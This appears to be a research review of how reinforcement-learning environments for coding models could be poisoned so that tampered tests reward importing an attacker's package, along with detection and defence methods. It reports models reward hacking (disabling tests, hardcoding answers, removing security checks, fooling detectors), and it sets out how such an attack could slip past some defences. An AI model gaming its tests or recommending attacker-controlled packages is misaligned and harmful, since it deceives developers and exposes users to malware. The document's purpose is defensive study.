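No published experiment has rewarded a coding model for importing an attacker's package, but researchers have tested several parts of the process separately. Some deliberately poisoned a model's training, while others studied accidentally faulty tests and what models learned from them. Their results bear on the four conditions the attack needs: the model sometimes writes the import, the sandbox can load the package, attempts that import it score higher on the tests, and the habit carries over to users' tasks.

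### A backdoor planted through rewards

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. Guo and colleagues planted one by adding 200 poisoned tasks to an RLVR training set, about 2% of the data. They changed only the prompts, not the verifier, so that a model that refused a harmful request also lost the reward for an ordinary task.

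In one set of runs, the ordinary training data was 10,000 programming problems. The table compares models trained only on those problems with models also trained on the poisoned tasks.

| Model | Harmful answers with the trigger, clean training | Harmful answers with the trigger, poisoned training | Coding score, clean training | Coding score, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.0% | 74.9% | 38.8 | 39.2 |
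| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.2% | 64.3% | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.8% | 62.8% | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 68.0% | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.4% | 76.3% | 32.4 | 33.2 |

Poisoning raised the average rate of harmful answers from about 15% to 69%. Coding scores changed by less than a point in either direction, and safety scores without the trigger stayed within 0.6 points of those from clean training. A developer who checked only the usual scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

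As in the tampered date-reading test, the model earns the reward only if it also does something the ordinary task doesn't require. This makes the experiment good evidence for the condition about tests. It shows that a few hundred tasks can be enough to teach an unwanted behaviour once the reward favours it.

The result is weaker evidence about whether a model would write the import in the first place. Before any training, the five models gave harmful answers to 9% to 25% of the triggered requests, so training had many such answers to reinforce. Invented package names usually start at a far lower rate, about one in 7,700 answers even for the names that all five of Churilov's models shared.

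Guo and colleagues also picked poisoned tasks on which other models had given mixed results. When they skipped this selection, the attack's success rate fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on three safety benchmarks. This drop is expected under GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward.

The backdoor also worked on unfamiliar kinds of requests. On benchmarks of harmful agent tasks and risky code, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model complied 81.9% of the time when the trigger was present, up from 21.7% before training. After supervised fine-tuning on the same number of poisoned examples, it complied only 38.9% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, so a package preference learned from rewards might spread further than the one they studied.

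But all of those test prompts contained the trigger, which ordinary users' requests would not. The researchers also say their method is limited to making models comply with forbidden requests. Their results don't show that rewards can teach a model to write a particular string it rarely produces, such as a package name.

### Poisoned simulators and training partners

Two other experiments show that an attacker can shape what an agent learns without access to the reward calculation. Both used control agents, which choose movements in a game or for a robot, rather than language models.

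Developers often train such agents alongside ready-made agents from other people. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker supplies one of these training partners, which influences the victim only through moves the environment allows. Poisoning 3% of the training data cut the victim's average total reward by 80%. The paper's conference version reports a peak attack success rate above 90%.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* gives the attacker control of the simulator. If the trigger appears and the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces the agent's next few moves with random ones. Random moves usually score badly, so the agent learns to take the chosen action even though nobody has altered the developer's reward. The attack, called Daze, worked in Atari games and simulated robotics. The learned behaviour also carried over to a real wheeled robot, which accelerated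 into a crash at an intersection.

Daze suggests a variation on the tampered test. If an attacker who controlled only a training image broke the usual way of reading dates in that image, solutions that used `PACKAGE-X` would pass an untampered test more often than other solutions. The developers' usual check would catch this if their reference solution used the broken method, but not if it used `PACKAGE-X`. Nobody appears to have tried this with a coding model.

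Control agents also find the behaviour the attacker wants more easily than language models do. An agent in an Atari game chooses from a short list of actions and will soon try all of them by chance, whereas a language model has to produce one particular package name out of an enormous number of possibilities. These experiments therefore support the claim that an environment's supplier can make a chosen behaviour earn reward, but they provide almost no evidence about how a model would come to write the import.

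### Code models that learn from an attacker's examples

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained code models to write insecure code when the surrounding program followed a certain formatting style. In their strongest result, when the style was present, 95% of completions from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model failed to check their input properly, a common security weakness. The model's scores on HumanEval and MBPP fell by less than 6%.

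The researchers found that 68 of the 100 leading Python projects they examined require contributors to follow a particular style, so a developer could trigger the behaviour in the course of ordinary work, without the attacker changing the prompt. A rewarded import could similarly depend on something ordinary in a user's project, such as a file containing many dates.

However, the attacker in this experiment does all the fine-tuning and then publishes the model. The training sets were also large, with 13,638 to 32,706 examples per weakness. The model imitates insecure code that the attacker has prepared, so it doesn't have to discover anything, and no test decides what to reinforce. The experiment supports only part of the condition about carry-over, namely that a model can produce attacker-chosen code in realistic programs and still do well on benchmarks.

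Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment is closer to the package attack, because the behaviour they planted was an import.

### How often ordinary tests reward wrong code

Someone who slipped a tampered test into a training set would be adding it to many already faulty tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examined 5,016 records of an AI agent's work that developers used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers kept each record because the agent's code passed the task's tests.

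The audit compared 873 of the agent's fixes with the correct fixes, usually by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. The two behaved differently on at least one input in 60.7% of cases. In 169 cases (19.4%), they differed on an input that the task description covers.

The 19.4% still includes many harmless differences, such as the order of items in a list. An AI reviewer judged 60 of the 169 fixes to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. By that count, 6.9% of the 873 fixes were wrong even though they had passed the tests. A second AI reviewer judged more of them wrong. Both reviewers judged 6.4% wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. No person checked these labels. The sample left out fixes identical to the correct one, about 7% of those the audit extracted, so the rates for the whole dataset would be slightly lower. In a second public dataset, R2E-Gym, the first reviewer judged 5.4% of 485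 fixes to be wrong.

Some of the wrong fixes look like deliberate attempts to pass the test. One checked for the exact file path that the test used. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. A third removed security checks from a login component. Tests therefore sometimes reward insecure code even without an attacker.

Unlike the tampered date-reading test, which rejects correct programs, these tests accept wrong ones. But tests that reject correct programs are common too. The audit cites an OpenAI review of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. The review found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected some correct solutions. The rate for easier tasks may well be lower. Still, a developer who noticed a task failing correct programs would usually have good reason to blame careless test-writing rather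 than an attacker.

The audit involved no model training, so it supports the condition about tests only indirectly. It shows that faulty rewards get into real training data, but not what a model learns from them.

### Training on leaky tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured what models learn from tests that accept some wrong programs. The study trained two versions of a small Qwen coding model with GRPO, using the same 250 MBPP tasks, random seeds and amount of compute. One version was rewarded using MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps, and the study fixed its main comparison in advance.

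On 292 problems that neither version had trained on, the version with the weaker tests ended 0.20 percentage points behind. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, well within the study's 1.5-point limit. The gap was this small even though many rewards were faulty. On the tasks that an earlier check had identified as leaky, 45.9% of passing attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Of the 2,821 such attempts, just under half contained real errors. The rest failed because of problems such as time limits and faults in the extra tests.

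Training didn't make these errors detectably more common, even in a follow-up that ran twice as long. Nine of the 11 recurring errors were at least as common among the untrained models' passing attempts as among the trained models'. Two other small models showed a similar pattern.

This offers limited reassurance about tampered tests, because a leaky test creates a much weaker incentive than a tampered one. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, two are wrong but pass a leaky test, and two fail. Under the GRPO formula, all six passing attempts get the same advantage, +0.58, so training doesn't favor the wrong programs over the correct ones. The tampered date-reading test gives correct programs a negative advantage unless they import `PACKAGE-X`.

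The errors were also too varied to form a single habit. In the largest group of recurring errors, the 55 programs that the study confirmed as wrong all differed from one another, whereas an import line is nearly the same every time. The study is good evidence that ordinary leaks do little harm to small models in short training runs, but weak evidence that a tampered test would be harmless.

### Rewards that depend on an irrelevant feature

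*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. The researchers trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% when the verifier worked properly. The researchers then built several faults into the verifier.

In one experiment, the verifier accepted an answer only if it was correct and not in English. This has the same structure as a test that accepts correct date-reading code only if it imports `PACKAGE-X`. At first almost every correct answer failed, because the models normally wrote in English. The models soon learned to avoid English, and their arithmetic improved too, though later than with a sound verifier.

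The Qwen model met the requirement by switching to Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify the text. A coding model might likewise find a way around a tampered test. If the test only searched the program's text for `PACKAGE-X`, the model could learn to mention the name in a comment, which would be useless to the attacker.

Egashira and colleagues also tried verifiers that accepted any answer containing a chosen word, whether or not the arithmetic was right. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly correct answers, and its accuracy stopped improving early. With "python", it began writing imitation Python code followed by made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarding that one word changed the model's whole way of answering, and rewarding an import might similarly change more than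 the import line, for better or worse.

To see why the words had different effects, the researchers rewarded a range of three-token phrases. Phrases that were rare before training usually had less influence. A rare phrase could still become common if it tended to appear in correct answers, but rare phrases associated with wrong answers faded. An attacker would therefore do better with a package that helped with the task than with one that hindered it.

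Mixing in correct rewards didn't reliably remove the habit. When the researchers used a sound verifier for one training step in ten, the models that had stopped improving mostly recovered their accuracy, but in most cases they kept producing the rewarded feature, which the sound verifier didn't penalize. A sound verifier wouldn't penalize an import of `PACKAGE-X` either if developers had installed the package throughout their training environments.

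These results support the conditions about the tests and, less strongly, about the model writing the import. They come from one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers did not test whether the new behaviors appeared in other tasks. A model can also already write in another language, but it may never have written an attacker's package name.

### When training doesn't find the flaw

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, provides the main evidence against the attack. The group built about 750 coding problems whose verifiers had 26 kinds of known flaws. With one kind, the verifier passed any program that contained a particular string in a comment, much like a crude test for an import. The problem descriptions included hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the flaw.

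The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and tried many versions of the training. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. In one run, the measure of reward hacking grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even that rate overstates the hacking, because the measure also counted honest attempts that had bugs but passed weak tests.

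EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When the prompt didn't ask for them, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen did so on fewer than 5%. Qwen's failure to learn the exploits may therefore not apply to other models.

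Other experiments have produced more reward hacking. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the cumulative rate of reward hacking reached 36.9% during GRPO training on real software projects when nobody repaired the faulty environments. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B on hackable coding environments, then tested it on new tasks that it could pass only by cheating or writing special cases. Earlier training meant to give the model a good character did not prevent the hacking.

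*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) offers a likely explanation for the mixed results. The researchers gave models a number puzzle with the file that tested the answer, so a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated. After that, several previously honest models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated on 96% of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning that model, its cheating stayed near zero.

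The examples may also have taught a particular way to cheat. The model that reached 96% almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while a model that learned from rewards alone changed the puzzle's target number. These were different models, so the examples may not fully explain the difference.

This suggests that the main obstacle for the package attack is getting the model to show the behaviour the first few times. In EleutherAI's experiment, the models rarely tried the exploit, so there was little to reinforce. A tampered test has the same problem and gives the model no hints. An attacker might get around this by also planting a few examples that mention `PACKAGE-X` in the fine-tuning data, but they would then have to poison two stages of training. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

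The number of examples needed is also unclear. Khalifa and colleagues found that three small models began cheating earlier when 10% or 20% of their 2,000 fine-tuning examples contained cheating than when 5% did. They concluded that the proportion matters, but the number of cheating examples also rose, from 100 to 200 and 400, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. In Guo and colleagues' attack, 200 poisoned tasks worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, which suggests that the number matters more, at least for that attack.

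### Whether a rewarded habit spreads

Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating spread from the number puzzle to the ordinary programming problems in HumanEval. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% in one Qwen coding model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so the rewards themselves seem to have spread the behaviour. An AI model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

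The models had learned to cheat by altering the puzzle's files, but on HumanEval they wrote the visible tests' expected answers directly into their programs. This suggests that a general tendency to game tests had spread. A package attacker instead needs one exact import to spread while the model otherwise behaves well.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins. The reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered had tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

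The habit also persisted in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the words even more. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of the words. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop contributed, in which developers reinforce a habit by training on a model's answers. A rewarded import could spread in the same way if developers fine-tuned later models on programs written by the poisoned one.

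This evidence is encouraging for an attacker, but a similar proportional increase can still leave a behaviour rare. Suppose tampered tests raise the import rate on training tasks twentyfold, from 4% to 80%. If the rate on users' tasks started at one import in 7,700 answers, the same proportional increase would bring it to about one in 385. That might be worthwhile to an attacker if the model is popular, but it is far from a reliable backdoor. Ordinary training would also discourage importing a missing package much more than it discourages a harmless metaphor.

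### Which conditions have evidence

| Condition | Nearest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes writes the import | Models found and reinforced an unusual way of answering in Egashira and colleagues' work, but rarely found coding exploits in EleutherAI's | Whether rewards can make an invented package name common |
| The sandbox can load the package | Some training systems let models download packages | Whether an outsider's package could get into the environments used for scoring |
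| The tests favour the import | Guo and colleagues taught an unwanted behaviour with 200 tasks | Whether a test that requires an import would get past developers' checks |
| The habit carries over, and the attacker controls the name | OpenAI's creature words spread beyond the setting in which the company rewarded them | Whether a rewarded import appears in unrelated tasks, and whether the model also tells users to install it |

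Carry-over is the biggest gap, because nobody appears to have rewarded an import and then looked for it elsewhere.

### An experiment with a harmless package

Researchers could test this safely with a package that only reads dates, hosted on a private registry inside a network with no internet connection. To stop anyone from exploiting the result, they would first register the same name on the public registries as an empty placeholder, and would not release the trained models.

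The basic design could follow the leaky-test study, with two versions of the training that differ only in their tests. Both would use 10,000 ordinary programming tasks and 200 date-reading tasks, roughly the mixture in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The date-reading tests would pass any correct program in one version, and only correct programs that import the package in the other. In both versions, the package would be available in every date-reading environment, and the task descriptions would not mention it.

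The researchers would have to measure how often the model writes each package name before training. They could then compare a name that appears in about 4% of its attempts with one that it almost never writes. If training made only the more common name a habit, that would support the idea that attackers depend on existing hallucinations. If neither name became a habit, the experiment couldn't show whether such habits carry over.

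Researchers could also vary whether the package is installed for the ordinary tasks. In some runs it would be missing from those tasks' environments, so an unnecessary import would crash the program. In others it would be installed in every environment. Comparing the results would show how much the normal failures after a wrong import protect developers.

After training, the models would answer four sets of new prompts:

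- date-reading tasks in a sandbox that has the package
- the same tasks in a sandbox without it
- programming tasks that have nothing to do with dates
- ordinary users' questions, with no sandbox or tests

The researchers would separately count working imports, install commands and mere mentions of the name, because these would not be equally useful to an attacker.

Detecting rare behaviour requires large samples. If a model never writes the import in 3,000 independent answers, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 7,700 would take about 23,000 answers. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because thousands of answers from one trained model are evidence about only that model. With five pairs of runs, the leaky-test study's exact significance test could not give a p-value below about 0.031, however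 large the effect was, and a sixth pair would halve that limit.

Finally, the researchers could continue training the poisoned models on ordinary tasks and measure how quickly the import disappeared from their code. If it disappeared after a few hundred steps, it would threaten users only when the tampered tasks came near the end of training. A longer-lasting import could reach users even if the developers had removed those tasks from the training set months earlier.

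## Checking training tasks and generated dependencies

Developers can look for signs of a tampered task before training, during training, and in the finished model's behaviour. Users can also check the packages a model recommends. Most published defences were built for reward hacking or ordinary package hallucination, so their success rates don't directly apply to tests that reward importing an attacker's package.

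### Where tasks come from

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) lists six sources for its coding tasks: GitHub changes and their linked issues, requests from the company's own employees, detailed specifications, existing source code, public task collections and licensed data vendors. An attacker would need to be an insider to tamper with an employee's request, but anyone can publish a task collection.

A useful provenance record would list the people or programs that wrote each task's tests, built its container image and supplied its reference solution. Developers could then rewrite tests from suppliers they have little reason to trust, and check more closely any task in which one outsider supplied all three parts. If they later found one tampered task, they could use the record to identify which others to remove.

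The record wouldn't expose a project owner who openly added `PACKAGE-X` as a dependency, because every entry would be accurate and the project might be genuine.

### Approved packages and hashes

Developers can also list the packages in each image, set aside those on an approved list and ask why the rest are there. In the date-reading task, `PACKAGE-X` should stand out because Python can read dates without it. Unlike a malware scan, this check can catch the attacker's package while it is still harmless.

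Many real projects use obscure dependencies, so there are a lot to check. Counting how many training tasks use each package might shorten the list. Guo and colleagues needed about 200 poisoned tasks for their backdoor, and an attacker working at that scale would have to keep reusing the same package. A package that hardly anyone uses but that appears in 200 training tasks deserves a closer look.

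Ordinary cleaning won't remove an attacker-controlled dependency. Before training, Xiaomi deletes build logs, leftover patches and caches that might reveal a task's solution, but it keeps third-party dependencies so that projects can be rebuilt offline (*MiMo-V2.6*).

Once developers have approved a package, they can fix its version by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If the file changes, so does its hash, and pip can refuse to install it. This stops an attacker from getting a harmless version approved and then slipping a malicious one into the next build of the image.

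However, a hash doesn't show that the package was a good choice. If reviewers approve `PACKAGE-X`, its harmless version will match its hash, and the tampered test will keep rewarding the import. The hash also protects only the developers' machines, because a user who follows the model's advice will normally get the attacker's latest version.

### Correct solutions without the package

The usual check of a new task would miss the tampered date-reading test because the check never runs a correct solution that doesn't use `PACKAGE-X`. For each unusual package in a reference solution, developers could have a model write several solutions without that package and confirm with separately written tests that they work. If these solutions fail the task's own tests, either the task needs the package for a reason its description should state, or the tests are faulty.

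*MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar check based on ordinary attempts. A coding agent tries each task four times, and an auditing agent flags any failed solution that it considers correct. If each attempt had a 50% chance of importing `PACKAGE-X`, all four would import it only about 6% of the time, so the auditor would nearly always have a rejected solution without the package to examine. If the chance were 90%, the auditor would have none about 66% of the time. Explicitly asking for solutions without the package avoids relying on chance to produce them.

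Developers can also run a verifier and a stricter version of it on the same answers before any training. Ray (2026) did this with deliberately faulty verifiers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. The faulty code verifier accepted about 56% of the wrong programs, and the strict one accepted none.

That experiment looked for wrong programs that pass. Its main set of code cases contained no correct programs, so it couldn't have revealed a test that rejects them. To find a tampered test, developers would have to run many correct programs and look for those that the task's tests reject but an independent test suite accepts.

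None of this helps much if the task description requires `PACKAGE-X`. A reviewer would then have to question the requirement itself.

### Running the repairs

Developers who ask a language model to fix a faulty test should run the test it writes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 new tests meant to block known wrong solutions. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct solution. The faults that the audit traced included a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

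Asking another model to review the repairs was less reliable than running them. In a version of the process that didn't first run the tests on the correct solution, an AI judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Even among tests that had passed on the correct solution, 16 of the judge's 42 claims that a test blocked an exploit were wrong, counting only claims that execution could check.

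Eight tasks is a small sample, but later results suggest that repair works if developers run everything. The audit eventually produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one public training set, and each test passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong fix.

The audit added tests to make the checks stricter, but adding tests can't repair a tampered test like the date-reading one, which is already too strict. Treating the reference solution as the standard is also risky when the attacker may have written it. If a developer added a test that rejected unapproved imports, the attacker's reference solution would fail it, and an automatic process would discard the new test as defective. A repaired test should therefore have to accept at least one correct solution from an independent source.

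### Searching for exploits

Besides reviewing tests, Xiaomi had an agent try to cheat. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, this "hack agent" started from methods seen in early experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files or a preinstalled copy of the project. It found many others that the developers had not seen in training. The developers closed those routes and reran the agent until it could find no successful exploit in any environment. During the final training runs, confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts.

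An unsuccessful search for flaws in a task's tests is more reassuring when the model doing the search is stronger and the search is repeated. When the audit used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 tasks, it found 11 whose tests accepted a solution that behaved differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 in each of three runs, and 35 across the three runs combined. Some of those solutions may be valid alternatives.

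Even a very capable hack agent could miss the tampered date-reading test, because a program that uses `PACKAGE-X` still does the task. Developers would also have to give the agent the opposite assignment of doing the task properly but still failing the test.

### Sealed sandboxes

Once training starts, developers can cut the sandbox off from the internet. In *LEGO-RL*, network rules differ between the stages of a task, and a separate program with higher privileges enforces them so the model can't change them from inside the sandbox. The system also hides the project's history while the model works and withholds the tests until grading. Its developers added these measures after seeing models take shortcuts, at measured rates of 1.9% for downloading the reference fix and 2.4% to 19.4% for editing test files.

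Blocking network access would stop a model from downloading `PACKAGE-X` during an attempt. It would also keep new registrations from affecting the reward, because importing a package name the model invented would fail even if someone had just registered it. Any malware already in the image would have trouble contacting its operator.

Withholding the tests from the model also makes the attack harder. A model that can read a tampered test requiring `PACKAGE-X` may add the import just to pass. If the model can't see the test, it has to write the import for some other reason before training can reinforce it.

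But a sealed network doesn't stop the model from importing a package that is already in the image. Installing the tests' dependencies in the image in advance, as *LEGO-RL* does, could even help the attacker, because the preparation step may install `PACKAGE-X` if the tampered test lists it as a dependency. The approved list therefore has to cover the tests' dependencies as well as the project's. A sealed image makes that check easier because its contents don't change between attempts.

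The researchers themselves say that the defences address the failures they observed and don't guarantee protection against every way of exploiting a reward.

### Repairing environments during training

Lu and colleagues repaired faulty environments while the model was training. Their system leaves the reward for a suspicious attempt unchanged, so the model gains nothing in that step by hiding what it did. A second model then proposes a change to the environment. The system accepts the change only if the task description and scored checks remain intact, the suspicious solution now fails, and the reference solution and earlier unsuspicious solutions still pass.

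Online repair cut the average rate of reward hacking over training from 36.9% to 0.06%. Each figure comes from a single run out of the study's 20, which had different conditions.

Most of that drop probably came from good detection rather than the repairs. With the same detectors but without repairs, hacking averaged 0.14% when the researchers gave flagged attempts no reward and 0.23% when they excluded those attempts from training. Repair more clearly improved coding ability. The model trained in the repaired environments solved 46.7% of new tasks at least once in eight tries, compared with 38.3% and 40.0% for the two alternatives.

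The system probably wouldn't detect a test that works exactly as its attacker intended. Its detectors check for changes to the tests, access to hidden data, interference with the way the tests compare results, and passing solutions that disagree on new inputs. A solution that uses `PACKAGE-X` to read dates correctly would trigger none of them. One detector reruns solutions in a cleaner sandbox, but it removes stray data files and environment variables, and removing those wouldn't affect an installed package. The system also examines only attempts that pass, so it would never examine the correct solutions that the tampered test rejected.

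Even if a developer added a detector for unusual imports, the repair process couldn't fix the problem it flagged. The process would need a change that made the model's solution fail while the attacker's reference solution, which imports the same package, still passed. The system would find no such change and would treat the alarm as false, as it did with all 448 false alarms the researchers audited. Developers would have to let the system treat the reference solution and the scored checks, which it currently protects, as possibly faulty.

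Xiaomi uses another method that might weaken the reward for an unnecessary import. An AI grader compares the passing solutions to a task and shifts credit towards the better ones, based partly on whether they make only the changes the task needs. In the milder tampered test from earlier, all four importing attempts pass, as do two of the other four. Under the formula in *MiMo-V2.6*, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the importing attempts start with an average advantage of +0.25 and the others with −0.25. If the grader gave each importing pass half the weight of each of the other two passes, the averages would become about +0.19 and −0.19.

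Training would still favour the import, but less strongly. If only attempts that import the package pass the test, the grader would have no better passing solution to reward.

### Comparing imports before and after training

If checks miss a tampered test, developers may still be able to detect its effect by giving the model the same prompts before and after training and comparing the packages it imports or tells users to install. This is a proposal, and its reliability is unknown.

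Suppose a package appears in one of every 7,700 answers before training and one of every 385 afterwards. In 10,000 answers, the expected count would rise from about one to about 26, which developers would easily notice. Many harmless packages would also become more common, because training teaches the model which libraries suit its tasks. Developers could first check the packages that increased most and were not on the approved list.

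To find out what caused an increase, developers could train another copy of the model without the suspected tasks. A short run on a small model is more realistic than a full-scale run, which would be expensive. Xiaomi spent $0.9 million on reinforcement learning for the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model and $2.6 million for the larger one.

The comparison should cover the topics of the training tasks, because a model that imports `PACKAGE-X` only to read dates will look normal on a test about websites. It should also include sandboxes with the same packages as the training images, because a model that first checks whether the package is installed will look normal in any sandbox that doesn't have it. The comparison would still miss a habit that depended on a cue nobody thought to include.

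Developers might get an earlier warning from the training records by comparing, for each package, how often attempts pass with and without the import. Suppose that in each of ten groups of eight attempts, the only attempt that passes is also the only one that imports `PACKAGE-X`. If the import had nothing to do with passing, the chance of the two coinciding in every group would be about one in a billion.

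A legitimate library that the tests need would produce the same pattern, so developers could use the result only to decide what to investigate. They would also have to start comparing attempts early, because once every attempt imports the package, there are none without it to compare against.

### Restricting the names a model can write

The simplest way to stop a trained model from recommending invented packages is to prevent it from writing their names. *PackMonitor* does this for install commands. After the model writes `pip install`, a program blocks every token that can't lead to a name on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. It doesn't restrict the rest of the answer.

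On five small models, the share of invented package names fell to zero, from between 3.25% and 8.39%. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, and HumanEval scores didn't change. The drop to zero is almost guaranteed, because the program prevents the model from finishing an install command with a name that isn't on the list.

The names may still be wrong. The models kept naming packages, so listed names must have replaced at least some invented ones, and the researchers didn't measure whether those packages suited the task. The wrong name `tabula` would pass because it is on PyPI. The tests also covered only install commands in chat answers, not dependency files or coding agents that install packages themselves.

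Other methods make invented names less likely without ruling them out. Djire and colleagues compared seven such methods on eight small models in four programming languages. Retrieval-augmented generation, which adds information about real packages to the prompt, reduced hallucinations in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Self-refinement has the model criticise and revise its own answer. The other five methods change how the model chooses each token. The simplest, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token, and on average it gave the best balance between avoiding invented names and making useful recommendations. When prompts contained made-up package names, retrieval and self-refinement worked better than the other five.

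*PackMonitor* also tested retrieval and self-refinement. Retrieval raised the hallucination rate of one model from 3.25% to 3.33%. Self-refinement lowered the rate for all five models, but never below 1.95%.

These methods would probably do little to counter a preference learned in training. Greedy decoding would make the problem worse if `PACKAGE-X` had become the model's most likely answer, and self-refinement would rely on the same model to correct its own preference. Retrieval might help by suggesting better packages, but an attacker can plant documents for it to find, as *ImportSnare* showed.

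### When the attacker already owns the name

All of these defences accept any name that is on the registry, so an attacker can get a hallucinated package name past them by registering it. A defence that uses a saved list will accept the name once the list is next updated. An existence check would also accept `PACKAGE-X` from a poisoned model, because the attack only works if the package is on the registry.

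Defenders can ask for more than existence. The table shows how some simple rules would treat four kinds of package.

| Rule | Invented name that nobody has registered | Attacker's package, one week old | Attacker's package, one year old | Good package, one week old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name is on the registry | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The package is at least 90 days old | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked for now |
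| The publisher has other established packages | Blocked | Usually blocked | Depends on the attacker's other packages | Blocked if it is the publisher's first |
| The name is on an approved list | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked unless a reviewer approved it | Blocked until review |

A minimum age gives researchers time to find malware. PyPI quarantined the malicious litellm versions within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have protected users. The rule has to apply to each release as well as to the package, because an attacker can add malware to an older package in an update. However, waiting delays urgent security fixes.

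Checking a package's age is a weaker defence against a poisoned model than against ordinary slopsquatting. The attacker would usually need the package to exist before training began, and months might pass before users got the model. By then, `PACKAGE-X` could be old enough to pass the check and have a series of harmless releases.

Other details on a package's registry page can raise suspicion. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* combines a package's age, number of releases, author information and summary to estimate the probability of a problem. On answers to prompts about niche or invented libraries, this method raised ten flags that an existence check did not. All ten came from two packages, with an estimated probability of only about 30%, and the researchers didn't conclude that either package was malicious. Reviewers can use such a score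 to decide which packages to check, but blocking every package with a similar score would stop a lot of legitimate work.

Raj and Sahu's detector has two layers, an existence check and a classifier for registered packages. The classifier uses ten features, eight based on the package's name and two on its registry metadata. With retries and the larger backup model, the system produced code with no flagged packages for 228 of 300 prompts, or 76%. That figure counts an answer as clean if the detector flagged nothing, so it doesn't show how many bad packages the detector missed.

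A one-line rule that checked only the number of maintainers and whether the package had a GitHub link did about as well as the classifier. An attacker could easily add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu did not test packages with faked details. They also found that the classifier would wrongly flag good new packages, possibly for months. Publisher history is harder to fake than a link, but an attacker can build up a history by publishing harmless packages or take over an established publisher's account.

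An approved list is the strictest of these rules because an attacker has to get a package past a reviewer and can't succeed just by waiting. It works against both invented names and names that a poisoned model has been trained to choose. However, someone has to keep the list up to date by reviewing each package and its dependencies, responding to requests for new packages and removing those that change owners.

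*PackMonitor* can use a custom list of packages instead of all of PyPI, but a short list might lead the model to choose an approved package that doesn't do the job. It is safer for a company to enforce the list at installation, for example by letting machines install only from a company registry that holds approved packages. Unapproved packages then fail to install, whether the name comes from the model or a copied file, and even when an agent runs the command.
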